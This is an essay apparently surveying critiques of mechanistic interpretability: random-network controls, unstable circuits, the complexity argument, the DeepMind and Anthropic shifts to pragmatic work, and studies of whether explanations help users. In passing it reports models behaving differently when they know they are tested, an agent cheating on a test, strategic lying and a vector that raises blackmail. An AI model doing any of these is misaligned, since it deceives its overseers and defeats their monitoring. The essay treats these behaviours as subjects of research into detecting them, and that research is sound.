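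Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9%, while one of the others recovered only three of the 3,200 features. Good reconstruction therefore appears to be weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

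Some researchers now run such controls on their own findings. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect how fine-tuning alters a model's activations, and found a shift 15.9 standard deviations beyond the usual variation between training runs. With a random dictionary in place of the trained SAE, the shift was 16.4 standard deviations. The effect of fine-tuning is real, then, but the features the SAE had learned were not needed to detect it. (This was a single run with one random dictionary.)

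### Dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. This analysis did not correct for the number of tests. A scan measures many places at once, and a threshold of 0.05 produces about 50 false positives in every 1,000 tests of pure noise.

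*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from every major family of interpretability methods and turns the randomisation control into the formal test whose formula appears above. Its three demonstrations compare probes on a trained language model with probes on 100 random versions of it, and the results differ.

Probes for the sentiment of film reviews easily beat guessing on every layer of BERT, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat the usual baseline of always naming the most common category. Much of this information is in the words themselves ("the" is always an article), so probes can still find it after random layers. The late layers of a small Pythia model beat the random versions at giving the latitude and longitude of place names,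 by about 25 times the spread among them, though the gain in accuracy was slight.

These results don't rule out that BERT represents sentiment. The probes used only 1,000 sentences, and BERT's advantage over random networks was growing towards the later layers, so a larger test might have detected a difference. In the geography experiment, the researchers kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and these already predicted location fairly well. The control therefore measured only what the layers added, and left out the geographic information already in the embeddings.

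Correcting for the number of tests removes the simplest false alarms, and comparing results with those from random networks catches many of the others. But the deepest problem, according to *Dead Salmons*, is that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well, in which case more data will not help to choose between them.

### Does intervening on the network help?

A probe can only find correlations, so researchers test for causation by changing something inside the network and observing the effect. If removing a component destroys a behaviour, the component had some causal role in it, and the network does use the information in question. But the researcher may still have described the component incorrectly, as a study of a computer chip shows.

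Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the processor in an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely, down to each of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and some of these transistors were necessary for only one game. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might have concluded that one of them was dedicated to Donkey Kong.

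The experiment was sound and the causal finding was true, but the description was wrong. These transistors carry out simple steps such as part of an addition, and one game happened to need a step that the others did not. An analysis of the wiring also wrongly sorted the transistors into several types, when the chip physically has only one.

This counts against Potts's argument that neural networks should be easier to study than living things because researchers have full access to them. Jonas and Kording had full access to a much simpler system, and standard methods still didn't reveal how it worked. But they thought disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers who look for circuits do something like this when they choose a narrow task, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

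Redundancy is harder to avoid. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Removing either neuron leaves the output correct, because the other is still there. A researcher looking for the circuit would find that A alone, B alone, and both together each reproduce the network perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. The researcher can resolve it by setting X to 0 and forcing A to 1. The network then outputs 1, but it would output 0 if only B mattered. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the A-only account in the same way, so both neurons belong in the explanation.

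Real networks may contain many such backups, and nobody knows in advance which experiment will tell them apart. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways, and more than one algorithm passed the causal tests perfectly.

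Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss the response that an explanation does not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for someone who wants to remove a behaviour and can check that it has gone, but less reassuring for someone who wants to know what the network will do in a new situation, because two explanations that agreed on every test so far may predict different behaviour there.

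The causal tests that several algorithms passed are called interchange interventions. A researcher runs a proposed algorithm on two inputs, swaps one intermediate value between the runs and notes the new answer. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap inside the network and checks whether its answer changes in the same way. Finding the corresponding swap requires a map from the algorithm's values to the network's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some map will match any network to any algorithm if there is no limit on the map's complexity. They then matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for choosing the right name in a sentence, with 100% accuracy. Those models could not do the task, so the algorithm came from the complicated map. Allowing only linear maps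 avoids this problem but assumes that the network stores information linearly, and there is good evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways.

Interventions can also go wrong for technical reasons. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes six faults that produce a plausible number instead of an error message. In some architectures, for example, a common way of scoring attention heads overstated their contribution threefold. In another case, researchers could have measured a layer after the decision had already been computed, and drawn the wrong conclusion about where that happened. The six faults come from one research programme on four models, and each appeared in only one or two of the models, so it is unclear how common they are elsewhere.

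### Do researchers find the same circuit twice?

If a circuit describes the network, a slightly different set of examples should lead to roughly the same circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) tested this on three language models and three standard tasks. It measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number of distinct connections in the two combined. Two circuits of 20 connections each that share 15 have 25 distinct connections between them, so their overlap is 0.6.

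They drew new datasets at random from the original examples, allowing repeats, and searched for the circuit again each time. The average overlap was 0.561. These circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs. The overlap was higher with freshly generated examples (0.79) and reworded prompts (0.80).

Changing the settings of the search had a greater effect. On a task that involves completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, changing two settings reduced the overlap with the most typical circuit to 0.086. The typical circuit had 28 connections and the new one had 10, with only three in common. Yet the two circuits did almost equally well: their outputs differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of inputs. Low overlap is less of a problem when it reflects only a difference in size. Another combination of settings produced a circuit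 with 16 connections, all of them among the same 28, and its overlap was 0.571.

Some of the variation comes from the network itself. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the effect of each connection exactly, it still varied from one input to the next, typically by about half its average size. With the fast approximations that most searches use, the variation was larger than the average effect. They note that this instability would be expected if no unique circuit existed, but that it could also come from small samples and rough approximations, which better methods might fix. They studied only one family of search methods in detail, and only tasks with clear-cut rules. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets exceeds 0.8, a standard that their own circuits missed on average.

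Instability alone does not mean that circuits are arbitrary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tests whether they are by comparing published circuits with random ones from the same network. It also sets three strict requirements: the circuit should perform as well as the whole model, the rest of the model should be unable to do the task without it, and it should contain no unnecessary connections. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers, the induction circuit met two of these requirements, the circuit for completing Python documentation met one, and the circuits for choosing a name and for choosing a later year met none. Shi and colleagues could delete about half the connections in the later-year circuit without making it less faithful.

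All four circuits did far better when compared with random circuits. The name and later-year circuits reproduced the model's behaviour more faithfully than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This comparison can rule out that a circuit is an accident of the search, but it can't show that the circuit is complete or that the researcher has correctly described what each part does.

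### Predictions and planted mechanisms

A correct description should predict things that nobody used in constructing it. The claim that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong would have failed this test as soon as someone tried a fourth game that needed the transistor. But a successful prediction is good evidence only if rival explanations imply a different result. The labels that Heap and colleagues tested correctly predicted which words would activate a feature even in random networks, because a feature tied to one word is easy to predict. For a circuit, good evidence usually means correctly predicting the result of an intervention that nobody has tried.

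The most direct check is to plant a mechanism in a network and see whether the method recovers it. Shi and colleagues did this with two small transformers whose weights came from a compiler, a program that translates a short piece of code into a network, so the correct circuits were known in advance. Both planted circuits met all three strict requirements. This shows that the requirements can be met, which makes the other circuits' failures more informative. Korznikov and colleagues also ran a planted test, using artificial features, and most SAE designs failed it.

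If a method fails to find a planted mechanism, that is strong evidence against it, since planted mechanisms are usually easier to find. Success is weaker evidence in its favor, because a method that works on tidy compiled networks may fail on the redundancy that ordinary training seems to produce. Researchers could test the method on a normally trained network instead, but then they couldn't be sure which mechanism the network had learned.

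Goodfire ran into this difficulty in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The company tested a newer method, which explains blocks of neurons using learned features, on the later-year task in the small language model GPT-2. Earlier researchers had worked out how certain neurons in this model favour later years. The new method found features that promote larger numbers, but one of the most influential promoted 62 as an ending even when the starting year was 90, and Goodfire was not sure why. Several features may have to be read together. The "known" mechanism is also uncertain, since the published circuit for this task is one of the two that met none of Shi and colleagues' strict requirements, so it is hard to tell which account is wrong when the two disagree.

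### Bad methods or a bad field?

These results refute the general claim that the explanations are false. Gradient maps depend on what a network has learned, the features of trained models are more abstract than those of random ones, and the induction circuit meets most of a demanding standard. Researchers needed some explanations to pass in order to show that others failed.

A narrower claim is well supported, that a plausible explanation without a control is weak evidence about the network. This applies to many saliency maps, to probes compared only with guessing, to average scores for SAE labels and to circuits from a single dataset. Nobody seems to have counted how many published findings would hold up if the controls were added. The extra work is a poor excuse for leaving them out, since twenty random networks are enough for the formal test and some controls, such as shuffling the labels,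 don't require retraining the model. *Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, but researchers should then present their hypotheses as hypotheses.

Defenders can say that these are faults of particular methods and that better methods will correct them. That has happened to some extent, and the controls mostly came from people in the field. But some saliency methods were already in wide use when Adebayo and colleagues found that they ignored the network's weights. An early SAE study found that label scores differed between trained and random transformers, but it tested only one-layer models. The scores were in common use by the time Heap and colleagues found that they could fail to distinguish the two in larger models. Both cases suggest a habit of relying on a method before checking it thoroughly, which fits Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint that machine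 learning rewards new techniques more than careful checking.

Better research habits would not prevent several explanations from fitting the same behaviour equally well. If trained networks contain many redundant routes to the same answer, the true account of a behaviour may be a long list of overlapping mechanisms, and a small circuit will be at best part of it.

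## Can a large network be understood, and why did leading teams stop aiming for that?

An explanation of a network can be true but cover too little of it, or be too long for anyone to use. The second of the six claims is that every explanation of a large network will have at least one of these problems.

### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue for this claim in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers. They compare AI models with other complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts influence one another weakly and nonlinearly. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott think the complexity that makes large models opaque also makes them capable.

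Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from size. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a description that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long. That is less than a kilobyte, so the model is at least a billion times larger. If so short a description captured everything the model does, engineers could presumably use it to build a far smaller model, and the large one would have been unnecessary. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who argued similarly in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, somebody would have solved the problem long ago. A researcher can always shorten an explanation by leaving out the rare cases that fit no simple rule, but safety failures often occur in those cases.

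The size argument counts against a complete explanation that fits in one paragraph, but most people mean less than that by understanding. Engineers can understand an operating system without holding all of it in mind, because they know how it is organised and can find the part responsible for a fault. By that standard, people would understand a network if they could pick any behaviour and get a correct explanation of it with a reasonable amount of work.

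Size alone does not make a network impossible to understand. Understanding it would be impossible if each behaviour depended on small contributions from a large share of the network, because the explanation of even one behaviour would then be enormous. Hendrycks and Hiscott's best evidence for this is a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers analysed how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task. They took months to find the components involved, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. The study covers one case and used the tools available in 2023.

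*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from computational irreducibility, which means that for some systems there is no faster way to predict what they will do than to run them. If an advanced AI acting in the world is such a system, examining its internals will not reliably reveal in advance what it will do. But the essay grants that coarse models of a complex system may make robust, limited predictions. Those would be enough for many purposes. For example, an auditor checking whether a model will sabotage code does not need to predict its exact words.

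Hendrycks and Hiscott want less money and talent to go into explaining models by building up from neurons and circuits, though they would not end that work altogether. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, much as steering vectors do. This also counts as interpretability under the broad definition.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, propose in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. One reason to believe something like this is that networks work on inputs that were not in their training data, which a table of memorised answers could not do. However, the regularities a network has learned may still be numerous and interact in complicated ways.

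Hubinger's write-up of Olah's views contains a more specific hypothesis about how interpretability changes as networks improve. Very simple networks are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity for the concepts people use and form confused versions instead. As networks approach human ability, their concepts become crisp again and often resemble ours. Beyond human level, Olah expected the concepts to become increasingly alien.

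Olah's hypothesis is about how clear each concept is, while Hendrycks and Hiscott worry mostly about the number of parts and how they interact. Both could be right, because a stronger network might have clearer concepts and also need a much longer explanation.

### Four practical obstacles

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. It names four obstacles that researchers met when they tried to reverse-engineer large language models, all more specific than complexity.

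A network can store many more features than it has dimensions, provided that few are active at once. This is called **superposition**, and it works by giving each feature its own direction. A list of n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but when n is large, two random directions are almost at right angles, with a typical overlap (cosine similarity) of about 1/√n. The language model Qwen3-32B keeps 5,120 numbers for each token, so the typical overlap is about 0.014. If k features are active at strength 1, reading off an absent feature gives an error of about √(k/n) instead of zero. For Qwen3-32B, the error is about 0.06 with 20 active features, which a network could easily ignore, and about 0.31 with 500.

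If networks do this, individual neurons are the wrong units to study, and nothing in the weights shows which units are the right ones. A feature might also be spread over neurons in several layers, and researchers who study one layer at a time would then never see all of it.

**Approximation error.** SAEs were supposed to find the right units, but their copies of the activations are imperfect, and the errors matter more than the usual scores suggest. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one layer with an SAE's copy usually leaves the model predicting text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

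A common score hides this. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 (a measure of its errors in predicting the next token). The loss rises to 12.0 if researchers blank out one layer's activations, and to 2.13 if they insert an SAE's copy. The "loss recovered" is

(12.0 − 2.13) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 98.7%,

which looks excellent. But near a loss of 2.0, further improvement is very expensive. On a widely used formula that relates loss to computing power, a model trained with a tenth of the computing power would also have a loss of about 2.13. Studying a circuit of SAE features requires SAEs at several layers at once, which can make the loss worse still.

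In reply, Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, agreed with Bushnaq in general but pointed out that finding the right formula for a given model is hard. He also thought that SAEs could be useful despite their errors, and that nobody really knew how to judge their quality.

When researchers disable one component of a network, later components sometimes compensate, which is called **self-repair**. Suppose a model prefers the right answer by a margin of 5, and one attention head supplies 4 of that. If researchers remove the head and a later head responds by supplying 3, the margin falls only to 4, so the standard score credits the first head with 1 instead of 4. The later head changes its behaviour because of the intervention, unlike a simple backup, which does the same thing whether or not the first component works. The experiment therefore measures a network that differs from the intact one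 in two places.

Circuit analysis usually explains how a model computes one token, but an agent working on a programming task may produce tens of thousands of tokens, run programs and react to their output. The model picks each token partly at random and then reads it as input, so a small early difference can change everything that follows. Methods that use gradients to trace influence also fail at these random choices, because choosing a token is a discrete step with no gradient. A researcher could correctly explain how the model computed each token and still not know why, over an hour of work, the agent came to cheat on a test.

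These problems were already known by late 2025. That January, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) had listed the reconstruction errors of SAE-like methods among the field's unsolved problems. Nanda co-wrote the survey with, among others, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who announced his own team's change of course almost two years later.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

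In an essay published on 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues wrote that they were disappointed by how little progress ambitious reverse-engineering had made, in their own work and in others', and that most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now mattered. They also had a more hopeful reason for changing direction. Newer models showed behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising when they were being tested, and researchers had better ways to plant such behaviour in a model, so they could now run experiments on questions that had once been speculative.

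The team's experience with SAEs seems to have strongly influenced its change of aim. It spent much of 2024 on them, hoping that they could translate any activation into readable features. It judged progress by how well an SAE combined accurate reconstruction with sparsity, and some of its designs improved on that measure. But the team could not tell from a smaller reconstruction error what SAEs could be used for, or how small the error had to be. Nanda and colleagues say they learned much more from practical tasks, and SAEs did poorly on several of these.

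The team now recommends starting from a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests. The researcher then finds a proxy task for that goal and tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. The team still welcomes curiosity-driven projects but limits the initial exploration, ideally to two weeks, and then looks for an objective test of any findings.

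Urgency is part of the reason for this decision. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work, arrives within two to five years. But the team says it would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away.

The essay does not call reverse-engineering useless. Nanda and colleagues cannot rule out that it would succeed with more time and investment, and they do not ask everyone to stop. They call it "one bet among several" and argue that an additional researcher is likely to do more good elsewhere. They still value SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for. But they insist that ambitious work, like everything else, be judged by whether it helps with real tasks.

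They describe their new programme as something broader than mechanistic interpretability. Sceptics can therefore reasonably point out that any later successes will do little to vindicate the original goal. Successes that depend on a model's internals would still count in favour of interpretability in the wider sense.

### Anthropic's change of course

Anthropic's team had pursued the ambitious goal longer and more publicly. In April 2025, Amodei was still hoping for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes the team's historical aim as fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the preceding year, the team had moved towards research it expects to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

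Lindsey begins with the growing demand for interpretability research. Developers have relied heavily on reading what models write, including their reasoning, to catch bad behaviour. That may stop working as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less informative for monitoring than its predecessor's. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which its models have misbehaved.

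DeepMind's team was disappointed with what ambitious research had produced, but Lindsey emphasises that current safety work needs interpretability more than before. The DeepMind team has also kept basic science on how models think and generalise among its priorities, and it now studies models at several levels of abstraction rather than concentrating on taking them apart.

One of its newer tools, the Jacobian lens, illustrates what a different level of abstraction means. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change to each number in an earlier layer changes each number in a later layer. Researchers average these tables over many token positions and use the average in place of all the layers in between, which lets them translate activations from halfway through the model into words. In the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, such a tool might show "Texas" before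 the model has written anything, though it would not show which neurons produced it.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions add so much noise that they spoil the average. Their improved version sorts the activations into clusters, fits a separate table to each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate results a model used in its reasoning, although they call these findings preliminary.

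The two teams' decisions are good evidence that nobody should expect full understanding soon. Both were among the best-equipped groups in the world for the task, with direct access to leading models, and DeepMind's team says that near-complete reverse-engineering "still feel[s] far out of reach". But the decisions don't show that full understanding is impossible. Both teams were choosing how to spend the next few years, and a team in a hurry can have good reason not to pursue a reachable goal.

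### Objections to the pragmatic turn

Researchers seldom know in advance what basic science will be good for, as Potts's examples of number theory and information theory illustrate. If they must find a practical test within weeks, they will favour questions whose answers already have an obvious use.

Nanda and colleagues provide more direct evidence in their account of how Lindsey's team at Anthropic worked at the time. Lindsey found objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research, and was wary of focusing on them too much. One project began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in activation space that seemed to represent the character. Their first measurable question came after that, when they asked whether holding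 the model to that direction would make it harder to manipulate. Nanda and colleagues concede that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started from a proxy task.

They also think that Lindsey's team could risk exploring because it had excellent judgement and early access to new models, where there was plenty left to discover. Most researchers have neither advantage. Nanda opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after the essay appeared, with that team's work on a Claude model that could tell when it was being tested. The work had influenced his own thinking. According to the essay, the team started it out of curiosity about what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use.

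Another objection is that researchers can improve a measure without gaining the understanding it stands for. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie. The problem arose in practice in the Claude project, where several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test but did not bring out the bad behaviour that the successful vector revealed. Researchers who had aimed only to stop those remarks would have declared success too early.

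The DeepMind team proposes to keep checking whether the proxy still tracks the goal, and to change it if not. This is sensible, but it requires some understanding of the model that does not come from the proxy. Avoiding practical tasks does not prevent a measure from replacing understanding as the goal, since reconstruction error did so in the team's own earlier work.

Short deadlines may also be unfair to methods that need a long time to mature, as neural networks did. But a practical test finally persuaded the critics of neural networks, and reverse-engineering will probably have to pass one too.

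### Are neural networks already clean?

In October 2026, between the two announcements, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped to popularise superposition, argued that the entire difficulty rested on a mistake. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls an informal working hypothesis, proposes that the individual neurons of modern networks are mostly readable and that nobody needs an SAE to untangle them.

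Researchers first tried circuit analysis on InceptionV1, an image network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, which seemed to confirm that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, and 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. On this account, the original design had prevented the deep layers from learning properly, and weak tools made the result look even worse.

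Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will use the same neuron for unrelated things. The small versions instead had coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had several neurons for particular kinds. This partly supports Olah, since the concepts in the larger networks were clear. But the small networks were readable too, which counts against the stage of confused concepts that he expected in weaker networks.

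The essay also withdraws a famous example. In 2020, Cammarata, Olah and colleagues described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron retrieves it, and knows of no published circuit in which a feature is stored and retrieved this way.

The essay reports a preliminary audit of a language model, Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can take strongly negative or strongly positive values, and the audit treats these two "poles" separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with minor related ones, and another 7% or so had two related jobs, while 2–4% remained unexplained. Earlier figures were much lower. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that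 Cammarata started the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata thinks most neurons that appear to detect several unrelated things developed in small steps. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The combination would look arbitrary to anyone who saw only the end result. Other neurons looked arbitrary because of limits in the tools. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to fire on unrelated text because the tool covered only the preceding words, and often the next word was going to be "boat".

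### How far the evidence goes

The image results are the strongest because Cammarata changed the architecture while holding size and data fixed. They show that superposition is not needed to explain the most famous messy network, but they don't rule it out in other networks. Anthropic researchers demonstrated in 2022 that small networks trained on artificial data do store more features than they have neurons.

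A model can also have readable neurons and still have superposition elsewhere. Each layer of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons, and all of them add their output to the same list of 5,120 numbers, which later layers read. A list of that length has room for at most 5,120 directions at right angles to one another, so the neurons' outputs must overlap even if every neuron has only one function.

The 90% figure is less certain, as Cammarata admits, because it depends on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it and on what counts as a single job. About 97% of the neurons he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by strong activations alone, though the samples were small. An explanation that allows for growth by small steps is also flexible, since a determined person can link most pairs of concepts through some chain of associations. The retraining experiments reduce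 this worry because they let Cammarata watch the neurons grow. For the language model, the natural comparison is with random directions in the same layer or with the neurons of an untrained copy. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks can get good labels too.

Labels have been misleading before. Hendrycks and Hiscott recall a 2021 study in which a neuron in BERT responded to a clear pattern in one collection of sentences and to a different pattern in another. In 2023, Potts and colleagues tested labels from the OpenAI project on neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the labels that scored as most reliable were often wrong about when a neuron would be active, and changing those neurons had little or none of the effect that the labels implied. The same objection applies to any label that nobody has tested by intervening in the network, even if Cammarata could answer that these were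 older models and poor tools.

Nanda's team set a standard in 2025 that leads to a similar objection. They consider a feature that appears to represent awareness of being tested to be weak evidence, even if it has some causal effect. Showing that adding a certain vector makes the model blackmail people more often is stronger evidence, because others can check that result without accepting any interpretability concepts. By this standard, a readable neuron provides a promising hypothesis.

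The essay has also attracted attention outside the field. OpenAI and Goodfire have discussed a possible acquisition or partnership. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. His interest shows that the idea may be commercially valuable, but it isn't evidence about whether the idea is true.

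### Ninety per cent and 0.01 per cent

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models. In one audit, though, about 97% of neuron poles had one function or two related ones. Both figures can be right, because researchers can label a neuron without being able to explain the computation it is part of.

In the Dallas example, researchers could correctly label four neurons "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "Austin" and still not know how the model reaches its answer. It may get from Dallas to Texas and from there to Austin. Or it may have memorised that Dallas and "capital" go with Austin, in which case the Texas neuron is active but plays no part in the answer. To find out, researchers would have to switch "Texas" to "California" while the model runs. The answer would change to Sacramento if the model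 was using the state, and stay Austin if it was not.

A team can label most of a network's neurons and still explain very few of its connections. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each have up to 1,000,000 connections between them. A team that has labelled 1,800 of the 2,000 neurons and worked out what 90 of the connections do has labelled 90% of the neurons and explained 0.009% of the connections. Hilton's estimate may not be based on counting connections, and neither figure has an agreed unit. A list of neuron labels also doesn't describe how each connection's effect in a real model depends on what the other neurons are doing, or how attention heads move information between tokens.

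Failing to understand even a small share of the neurons can matter too. If an answer depends on 50 neurons and researchers understand a random 97% of all neurons, the chance that they understand all 50 is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%.

Readable neurons would still be a large step forward, because researchers could skip the SAE and its errors and start tracing connections between parts whose roles they already roughly know. That would weaken the superposition argument against reverse-engineering. But Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is mainly about the connections, and Cammarata's audit does not show how many connections a person would have to follow to explain one behaviour of a large model.

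## Do explanations help the people who rely on a model's output?

Even if researchers overcame these obstacles and could give a doctor a short, correct account of why a model suspects pneumonia, the doctor might diagnose no better than with the prediction alone. The third claim is that people who rely on a model's output usually gain nothing from explanations. Researchers can test this with a randomised experiment that gives explanations to only some participants. The main experiments use feature attributions, simple models with visible weights, or explanations written by a language model. They do not use circuits or SAE features, so they bear on mechanistic interpretability only indirectly.

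### The argument from track record

People rely on many things without knowing how they work, including medicines, which were Cho's example. Shen adds that heart patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually come to trust the device. Bettors back a chess expert on past results, even if only other experts could follow the expert's reasoning. For Shen, trusting a model likewise means expecting it to do a particular job under particular conditions, which people can check by testing it. People who are given an explanation must also decide whether to trust the explanation. They have reason to be careful, since some saliency maps ignore the weights of the network they are meant to explain.

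A track record has limits, though. If a model is right about 90% of patients, a doctor wants to know whether a particular patient is in the other 10%. A confidence score, which is not an explanation, may help with that. A record also covers only the conditions in which people compiled it, which was the problem with the pneumonia model. Shen concedes that interpretability can require less data than testing, and that it helps when people can't specify in advance everything they want from a model.

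### Rudin's criticism

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people who make high-stakes decisions do need to understand the model, but that explaining a black box doesn't give them that understanding. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* points out that a separate explanation can't match the black box on every input, because if it did, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

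Rudin recommends models simple enough to understand without a separate explanation, such as a short list of rules. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Rudin and her colleagues found that a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

Simple models are often as accurate as complex ones on the kind of data courts and banks keep in tables. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) cites several studies in which simple models did as well. A simple model can't match a chatbot, since nobody can write a short list of rules that holds a conversation. But even where a simple model is available, the people using it may not benefit from being able to read it.

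### Trust, discernment and accuracy

An explanation can make users trust a model more, help them tell when it is right, or make their final decisions more accurate. Researchers and companies often treat evidence of increased trust as evidence of the other two effects.

Explanations raise trust fairly consistently. The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) found a positive correlation that varied widely between studies. In medical imaging, 24 of the 33 assessments collected in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence. In the 128-person experiment reported in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised both trust and the feeling of understanding, and people who gained more of one tended to gain more of the other.

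People's trust in explained outputs may be misplaced. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% thought it important that AI explain its diagnoses. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the explanation methods tested.

A made-up example shows how trust can rise while accuracy falls. A loan officer and a model each assess 100 applications, and each is right about 70. Both are right about 45 and both are wrong about 5. In 25 cases only the model is right, and in the remaining 25 only the officer is. The officer sees the model's answer and may switch to it. The number of correct final decisions is

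45 + 25a + 25(1 − b),

where a is the share of cases in which the officer switches to the model when it is right, and b the share in which the officer switches when it is wrong. Suppose that explanations make the model seem more convincing in both situations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's trust, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Switches when the model is right (a) | 60% | 88% |
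| Switches when the model is wrong (b) | 20% | 80% |
| Final decisions that match the model | 70 | 92 |
| Correct final decisions | 80 | 72 |

The officer trusts the model more, follows it more and makes eight more mistakes.

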